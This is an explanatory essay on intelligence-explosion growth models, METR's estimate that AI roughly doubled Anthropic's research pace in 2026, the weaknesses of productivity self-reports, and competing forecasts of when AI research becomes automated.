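Nobody expects real generation times to fall to zero. In Solomonoff's example, faster chips need new factories, and the work needed for each doubling has grown. Ord thinks every kind of AI improvement will need some minimum time.

If no doubling of speed in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes one month. Speed does not become infinite in year four, as it would without the minimum, but from then on it multiplies by about 4,000 every year, compared with about 1.4 before AI took over the work.

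Ord considers a similar path plausible for AI as a whole, as long as each round keeps improving capability by about the same proportion. He divides it into four phases. In the first, human researchers drive progress, and growth is exponential at a human pace. In the second, AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential. In the third, the rounds are about as short as they can get, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate. In the last, capability levels off near a ceiling. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, growth in the third phase would be linear and the whole process would be much less extreme.

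In this picture, progress continues after it stops accelerating. A developer whose growth rate has stopped rising could still be at the start of the most eventful period, because the rate would then be at its highest. Data from the second phase would also be a poor guide to the third.

Ord lists several possible limits, starting with the most distant. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose some unfairly balanced games, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. A civilisation also has limited resources, and for a long time ours will have only one star. Silicon chips may reach their limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks may be far from the best possible use of those chips. AI could also lack the data to learn certain skills, especially those that depend on knowledge people rarely write down. Or self-improvement could stall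 before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the system that started it.

A software intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips would probably stop long before the first of these limits, once the best available algorithms were getting all they could out of those chips and the available data. Writers on superintelligence often assume that an explosion would continue to the first limit, and so they picture the resulting system as nearly all-knowing. We can't tell from the mathematics how far above human ability a software explosion would stop, and two explosions that started from different systems might stop at different levels.

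### What exactly would go to infinity

All of this depends on what A measures. Researchers rate chess programs, for example, in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every year. Both measures are reasonable, so a claim that AI progress is "faster than exponential" means little without the scale.

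The choice of measure has less effect on whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity on a particular date. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. The exception is a measure that has a maximum, because the original quantity can then reach infinity without anything strange happening.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, behaves somewhat like this. Suppose a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. If the chance is 1 percent, it completes half of its 69-hour tasks. If the chance falls to 0.1 percent, the horizon is about 690 hours, and at zero it is infinite, though the model has only gone from 99 percent to 100 percent reliable per hour on one kind of work. Ord points out that it might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or being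 creative, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

An infinite time horizon would not by itself shorten the rounds of AI development, because it measures how long a model can work, not how fast. METR's tests include no tasks longer than 16 hours of human time, so the measure will stop being informative well before it reaches infinity. A steeply rising time horizon is good evidence that AI can take over longer pieces of research, but it can't show that intelligence in general is exploding.

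### A short window without a singularity

The argument for a dangerous window doesn't require progress to become infinite, or even to grow faster than exponentially. Ord ends with the case in which AI makes progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. A year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and a six-month window would bring five years of it. Safety research, company decisions and laws would have to keep up, and most of them still depend on people.

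People inside the window would also find it hard to tell what kind of growth was under way. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. In the standard models, a rising growth rate means that capability reaches infinity at a finite date. But if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, though about 1,300 times higher after one year.

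More months of data would not settle the question, even in principle. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future of the process, and any finite run of figures fits a curve that later explodes, one that settles into a steady exponential, and one that levels off next month. Real measurements are also noisy, and near the thresholds a tiny difference changes the outcome. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it, and he thinks it is also worth watching how those returns change and how far generation times could fall.

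Developers could measure generation times directly, and Ord suggests requiring them to report them, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a company's pretraining runs shrank from three months to three weeks and each run still improved its models as much, progress would be about four times as fast, whatever the shape of the curve.

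## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before. METR had what it calls unprecedented access to the company's internal data. The estimate is the best evidence so far on how much AI already speeds up AI research, although most of the data behind it remains secret.

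### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. The scores covered some unreleased Anthropic models. But METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

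Anthropic invited the study while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

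For its main measurement, METR compared the trend in scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, before and after October 2025. The later trend is 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that redraws the chart, gives the later trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

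That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but its staff would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

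The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work. The newest models also increasingly score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks that the tests can't show how much better they have become. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

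### A jump or a lasting change of pace

The result depends a good deal on which models are included. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was a single leap and that progress has otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models allow this reading but thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

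dprkay agrees that a leap alone doesn't fit the data. However, a leap at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well. Mythos is a larger family of models than Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus, and a company can't move to a larger family every few months. On this reading, the part of the speed-up that is likely to last is closer to 1.6 than to 1.9. With so few models on the chart, it is hard to say which reading is better.

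### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can also speed up because it has more chips or a better training method. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. For example, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made gains easier to find without any increase in research effort. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

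METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but says this is substantially uncertain. If that share is right, Anthropic's pace has doubled, and the effects of the different causes simply add together, then Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

METR's finding on training compute doesn't show how the compute used for experiments changed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. In one version of the argument, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. If AI makes the research staff four times as productive, software progress speeds up about 2.1-fold with the same experimental compute. If the company also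 quadruples its experimental compute, progress speeds up fourfold, and the extra chips account for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. Dividing METR's 80 percent in the same proportion attributes 44 percentage points to AI labour and 36 to the extra chips.

An estimate of how fast Anthropic would be without AI should probably count much of the extra chips' effect as part of AI's contribution, because without AI the company would have had less reason to expand its experiments. But an estimate of how much software alone could speed up research should treat the extra chips as a separate cause, because a software-only acceleration has to work with the chips a company already has.

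### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It removed estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

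Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. He may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that outsiders have to rely on its judgement. It also discloses that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

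The redactions matter most for the question of what might stop the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips or human judgement is about to halt progress, and METR's staff were much better placed to look for such limits than anyone relying on published data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check which limits METR considered or how close each one was.

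METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Why researchers must have sped up by more than two

Cotra explains that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have considerably more than doubled researchers' output. Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms, and the growth of training compute did not speed up, so better algorithms had to supply the whole increase. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they accounted for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

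Finding better algorithms also takes experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra then adds an allowance for ideas running out faster at the higher pace. The human staff grows at about the same rate as before, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. This brings the estimate to about ten times the labour today. Cotra compares this to a researcher who experiences ten days for each day that passes outside.

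The squaring step assumes that experimental compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli thinks there was reason for it to grow in line with the extra labour instead. In that case, making algorithms improve 2.5 to three times as fast would take only about 2.5 to three times the labour. The same doubled pace could therefore reflect quite different amounts of help from AI, and which amount is right depends largely on figures that outsiders don't have.

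Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. However, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a literal fourfold uplift very unlikely. Such an uplift would be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour on the clock, without AI and without tiring. According to Mowshowitz, AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate is a good reason to revise such views upwards, but the staff reports are much weaker support for a figure as high as ten.

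### What the companies measure

Most of the internal figures in Anthropic's June 2026 essay show rapid gains. They cover different parts of the work, but none measures the speed of research as a whole.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality or importance |
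| Staff's estimate of their own output with Mythos Preview | Fourfold (median of 130 people, March 2026) | Rests on people's impressions |
| Speeding up a small training program | From about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026 | The goal and the test are fixed in advance |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another copy of Claude judges success, and the mix of tasks changes |
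| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | From 51 percent for Opus 4.5 to 64 percent for Mythos Preview | Only covers moments where the researcher had gone off course |

Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the increase still means that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's argument also assumes that code written today is as good and as concise as code written before 2025.

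That assumption is doubtful for AI-written code in general. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that about half of the AI agents' SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code is now about as good as human code, though not all of them agree.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. Because Anthropic selected for poor choices by the researchers, a score of 64 percent doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do.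 The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI was making research as a whole significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

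Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026), whereas METR's doubling is relative to the past pace. The two comparisons match only if nothing else about the company has changed.

OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. This figure measures how much the company uses AI. The increase could accompany a very large gain in research, or a modest one if most of the extra work is checking, repetition and discarded attempts.

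### Why self-reports mislead

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned which tasks experienced open-source developers could do with AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools made them about 20 percent slower. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, but it shows that even skilled people who have just finished the work can confidently mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

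Becker and colleagues began a larger trial in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are presumably among the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who signed up. Some developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes.

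In METR's survey (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. The difference makes sense because AI makes it quick to do tasks that were not worth the time before. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so they shouldn't be counted as four years of extra research.

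The respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, at a time when the trial found that it was slowing developers down. This is a reason to discount the survey's estimate that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, although the two results don't directly contradict each other because they come from different groups.

Anthropic's fourfold figure partly avoids the problem of low-value work, because the poll asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway. Anthropic still expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a smaller staff survey in the company's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

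Comparing two AI models is a better method than comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

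This design avoids two of the difficulties that spoiled the second trial, because nobody has to give up AI and everyone works on the same problem. It doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. AI also does best on tasks like this one, where progress is easy to measure by timing a program, so the gap between the two models may be smaller in research without such a measure. Still, such a large gain from one model to a later one is hard to reconcile with the view that AI's contribution to research has stopped growing.

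### Tests of research skill

To take over the rest of a researcher's job, AI needs skills that most coding tests don't cover, such as deciding which experiment to run. Choosing experiments well also reduces the compute needed, because a researcher can learn the same amount from fewer runs.

AI has improved quickly at the more routine parts of research. CORE-Bench, a benchmark that Anthropic cites, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. The benchmark does not test whether a model can come up with ideas for new studies.

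Anthropic has also tried agents on original safety research. The agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap in the weak-to-strong supervision problem, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had worked on it for about a week. The agents needed 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

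According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. The doubled pace therefore comes mostly from people working with AI. The speedup is more impressive in one respect because it came before full automation, but this also means nobody has yet observed how the self-improvement loop runs without people.

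### Why twice as fast is not yet self-sustaining

A doubled pace does not show that AI progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding human staff and chips. A company could double its pace with a tool that never improved. It would keep the new pace as long as it kept hiring people and buying chips. If it stopped, progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

METR's main chart compares one straight trend with another, so it can't show whether progress has moved to a faster but constant pace or is still accelerating. Continuing acceleration would make the line keep bending upwards, but one year of scores, with estimates that range from 1.1 to 2.9, is too little to show a bend.

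Cotra has good reason to think AI's help is still growing, because new ideas take more work and that help must increase just to keep the pace doubled. But the increase can still be too small, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the capabilities index has made research about 9 percent more productive, short of the threshold of about 15 percent.

Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency used to double every six months, AI has shortened that to three months, and the company then keeps its staff and number of chips fixed. At 9 percent per point, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort about 1.5-fold. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort and each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the next three doublings take 4.1, 5.5 and 7.5 months. The third takes longer than the original six months, even though AI has by then more than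 tripled the company's research effort.

Davidson takes METR's result as strong evidence that a moderately better model can add a lot of research labour, and hence that full automation is closer than he had thought. He changes his mind less about whether labour can substitute for chips. A doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, under which the speed-up would have stopped before it got this far, but a shortage of compute could still limit it later. Many algorithms may also bring gains only as training runs get larger. Overall, he considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely than before.

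Even Davidson's point about bottlenecks depends on whether experimental compute grew in step with AI labour. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to ensure it did. If so, the company avoided the bottleneck by buying more chips, and the past year is weak evidence about what AI labour could do without that extra compute.

The very high estimates from Anthropic's staff don't put the loop above the threshold either. They reported a fourfold uplift in March and about 12-fold by early November. At 29 points a year, the index rose by roughly 17 points in that time, so the threefold rise in reported uplift is only about 7 percent per point. This comparison is rough because the questions differed and Anthropic's index is not the public one that Cunningham and colleagues used.

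## Forecasts of when the transition starts and how long it lasts

The evidence from 2026 is compatible with superintelligence in 2027 and also with superintelligence in the 2030s. Forecasters disagree about which trend to extrapolate, and they often put dates on different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses these milestones:

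| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is far beyond human ability |

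The window would probably open between the first two milestones, when AI does most of the research but not all of it. To predict when it will open, a forecaster has to estimate how fast AI is taking over research. The length of the transition also depends on r, the returns to research effort, and on how much better software can get.

### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, leave the starting date aside. They assume that AI has just automated AI research, and simulate how far better software alone would take it. The simulation draws three inputs at random, many times over:

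- the initial speed-up of software progress, from 2-fold to 32-fold
- r at that moment, from 0.4 to 3.6
- the remaining room for improvement before software reaches its limits, from a million-fold to 10^16-fold.

They put about a 60 percent chance on more than three years of AI progress happening in under one year, and about a 20 percent chance on more than ten. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at the recent rate, which came from extra chips as well as better software.

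Of the three inputs, r makes the most difference. The following examples use the simple Jones model with λ = 1 and assume that efficiency triples every year before automation. If r is 3.6, even the smallest initial speed-up would take software to its ceiling in less than eight months. If r is 0.4, the largest initial speed-up would still produce only a 14-fold gain in the first year, which is less than two and a half years of progress at the pre-automation rate. The 60 percent figure therefore depends mostly on how likely r is to be high, and the data on r are poor.

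The most extreme outcomes depend on the ceiling, which Davidson estimated by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a comment on the paper, Davidson accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely, which implies that the 20 percent estimate is too low.

### AI 2027

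The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its speed-up figures compare the pace of algorithmic research with the pace human researchers would manage without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI agents automate much of the coding | 1.5 |
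| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 5 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| November 2027 | AI researcher far beyond the best humans | 250 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

At a speed-up of 25, a year's worth of research takes two weeks. From August to December, OpenBrain does about 27 years' worth. If algorithms account for half of all progress, that amounts to more than 13 years of overall progress in four months. Davidson and Houlden assign only a 20 percent probability to ten years of progress in a single year, so the scenario is among their most extreme cases.

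*AI 2027* places the intelligence explosion earlier than its writers' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. They kept the earlier date partly because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, which can come well before the median when the remaining probability stretches over decades. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. On the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they faced a trade-off because each added detail makes a scenario more useful to think about but less likely to come true.

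### How 2026 compared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's speed-up of research, on which the scenario depends, was at only 17 percent of the predicted level. A co-author replied that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of usefulness, had since passed the prediction.

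By August, the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) count the early-2026 chapter on coding automation as a success. They consider the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into one. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion surveys.

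Then METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up research 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grades, which had put reality behind the scenario, averaged many quantities, whereas the November figure covers only AI's speed-up of research, where reality had been furthest behind. Part of the reversal must also come from better information, since nobody outside the companies could measure that speed-up well in February.

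The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have also moved back and forth. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had slipped to late 2029. Newspapers reported the longer forecasts as a retreat. In its reply, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the group says it had never been confident of 2027. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought that milestone would probably come in 2027.

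These forecasts have shifted by a year or more within a few months. Forecasters are right to change their dates when the evidence changes, but shifts this large mean that no single version is reliable to the nearest year.

### One formula, many dates

The group's August method shows where such shifts come from. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

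| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder | Basis for the changed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 | Kokotajlo's central estimates |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 | Trend in Anthropic's staff surveys |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 | Anthropic's spring 2026 survey |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 | Upper figure from METR's trial with developers |

The results span 20 months, although every input has some evidence behind it. METR thinks its trial understated the benefit, and staff surveys probably overstate it. Kokotajlo argues that the trend in the surveys should still be taken seriously, because a constant bias would affect the level of uplift more than its growth. That is reasonable, but the bias may have grown if Anthropic's staff became more enthusiastic about AI as the models improved.

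### Why the November dates are so early

For their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
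| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their older model that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, without a feedback loop to accelerate it further. A person can therefore doubt that r exceeds 1 and still expect AI to take over AI research soon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, got a similar result by extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

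Most of these methods depend on the same few months of data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If the company's progress in 2026 included a one-time jump, several of these dates are too early.

The February date is the weakest. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as large as 1.7-fold by November, so keeping only the runs that matched this acceleration leaves the fastest few. That is the right procedure if the model is sound and the world is one of its fast cases, but such a surprising result is also a sign that the model is wrong, which would make its fastest runs a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and could not reach strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a smaller acceleration in May,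 the dates moved later.

They put 35 to 65 percent on top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, so they expect a fairly short transition. Their August update had lowered the probability of very fast transitions by accounting for the time needed to train a model with each new method. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote it, also set a six-month minimum for a quarter of the simulated transitions, to allow for sequential steps that the model leaves out. Lifland adjusted toward shorter transitions because AI may also speed up chip design and production.

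### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

The day after METR published its result, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The argument starts from Cotra's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Better models should speed the researchers up further, which should help them produce better models sooner.

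A simple calculation shows how this leads to a date within a year. Davidson notes that capability scores rose by about two years' worth of normal progress in the period METR studied. If that rise doubled the pace of progress, and every further two years' worth doubled it again, the speed-up would grow from 2-fold to 4-fold and then 8-fold, the same sequence Linch (2026) describes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*.

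- At four times the old pace, the next two years' worth of progress takes six months.
- At eight times, it takes three months.
- At 16 times, it takes six weeks.

After ten and a half months, Anthropic would have made six years of progress and be moving at 32 times the old pace. The infinite series fits within twelve months.

This calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that the coming year starts at a 4-fold pace, although METR found a pace of about 2-fold. If Anthropic first has to spend a year at the 2-fold pace, the series takes two years instead of one. If each doubling of the pace requires four times as much progress as the one before, the steps take six, 12 and then 24 months. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimates even imply that the pace would fall if the numbers of human staff and chips stopped growing.

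Cotra also considers starting values well above or below ten plausible. METR's estimates of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain too. The extrapolation is therefore better evidence that superintelligence within a year is possible than that it is likely.

Linch thinks superhuman AI could still come as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubled pace was a one-time gain. Compounding gains would bring that date forward by a year or two, but would have a larger effect on how long the transition lasts.

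### What groups of researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits and other firms. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

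The split could reflect inside knowledge, since company staff see unreleased models. It could also reflect who chooses to work at companies that aim to build such systems. The study can't settle this, and its sample isn't representative of the field. Many of the 182 people invited by Field and colleagues were found through papers on self-improvement or recommendations from other participants.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies that build models capable of AI research to keep them for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, outsiders may not learn that the transition has started until months later, as happened with METR's finding.

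In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave it 8 percent. If index points track effective compute steadily, as the AI Futures Project assumes, Anthropic's doubled pace is already a good part of the way to a tripling, with about three years left. Both forecasts now look too low, especially the superforecasters'.

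Jack Clark of Anthropic estimates a 60 percent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Both men know things outsiders don't, and their companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

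### The case for later dates

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, adapted the AI 2027 team's models in early 2025 and concluded that superhuman coders would arrive later than the team had forecast. Its forecasters expected bottlenecks in research, commercial pressure on AI companies to work on other things, and government intervention. A year later, they wrote that many of AI 2027's predictions had come uncomfortably close to reality. They also noted that the AI 2027 team had moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, then returned to earlier ones in 2026.

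The AI Futures Project and FutureSearch disagree partly because they were forecasting different things, so someone could accept both forecasts. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible. FutureSearch was forecasting what would actually happen, and two of its three reasons for delay have little to do with technical limits.

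Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms Nobel laureates across most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but considers it unlikely to come true. It also describes what would have to happen in the intervening months for the prediction to be on track, which is useful because both sides can check this before the deadline.

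METR's report has not persuaded everyone of the earliest dates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat less than 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. But Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Davidson says that whether progress would keep accelerating after that "could still go either way".

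The strongest reason for later dates is that AI still does best on tasks whose results can be clearly scored. Lifland moves the August model's dates for the automated coder later, partly because the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, which may not hold where synthetic data is unreliable. Halstead suspects that poor judgement and unreliable behaviour could come to limit coding automation even if technical skill keeps growing. Such problems would not appear in a trend until they began to slow progress, so a straight extrapolation from 2026 would miss them.

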